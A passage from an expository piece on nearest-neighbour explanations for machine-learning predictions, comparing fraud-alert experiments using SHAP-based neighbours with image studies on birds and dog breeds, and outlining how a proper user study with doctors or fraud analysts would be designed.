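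On the bank's data and two of three public datasets, these estimates mostly ranked the alerts better than the model's own confidence did. On the third public dataset, they were worse on average. On the bank's data, the estimates beat the model only once they used about 20 neighbours, many more than the three or five that people saw in the image studies. Estimates that ignored distance were the worst on every dataset.

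But the simulated user is a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a weighted vote. The simulation shows that the past transactions contain useful information, as the second network did for birds. A real analyst might misread the map or give more weight to a striking case. Weerts and colleagues mention their earlier study with people, in which SHAP explanations alone did not improve decisions about alerts.

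The display avoids one weakness of the image studies, most of which showed neighbours from the predicted class only. Here, if eight of the ten most similar alerts were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new one, even without seeing why the eight are similar. The analyst must still trust the distance measure, because no one can check by eye whether two sets of SHAP values are similar.

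This makes the dog experiment a better guide to such fields than the ImageNet one. The neighbours helped with everyday objects because people could see when a lorikeet was the wrong bird, but they misled people who couldn't tell one breed from another. Doctors who read scans every day may be closer to the first situation, since their training can help them notice a bad match. The results from the 11 machine-learning experts can't show this, because they were experts in the method, not the pictures. In a proper test, doctors or fraud analysts would decide real cases with known outcomes. Everyone would see the same prediction and confidence score, but only half would see the neighbours. The test should also include enough mistakes made with high confidence to measure how often people catch them, since neighbours hardly helped with those even on ImageNet.
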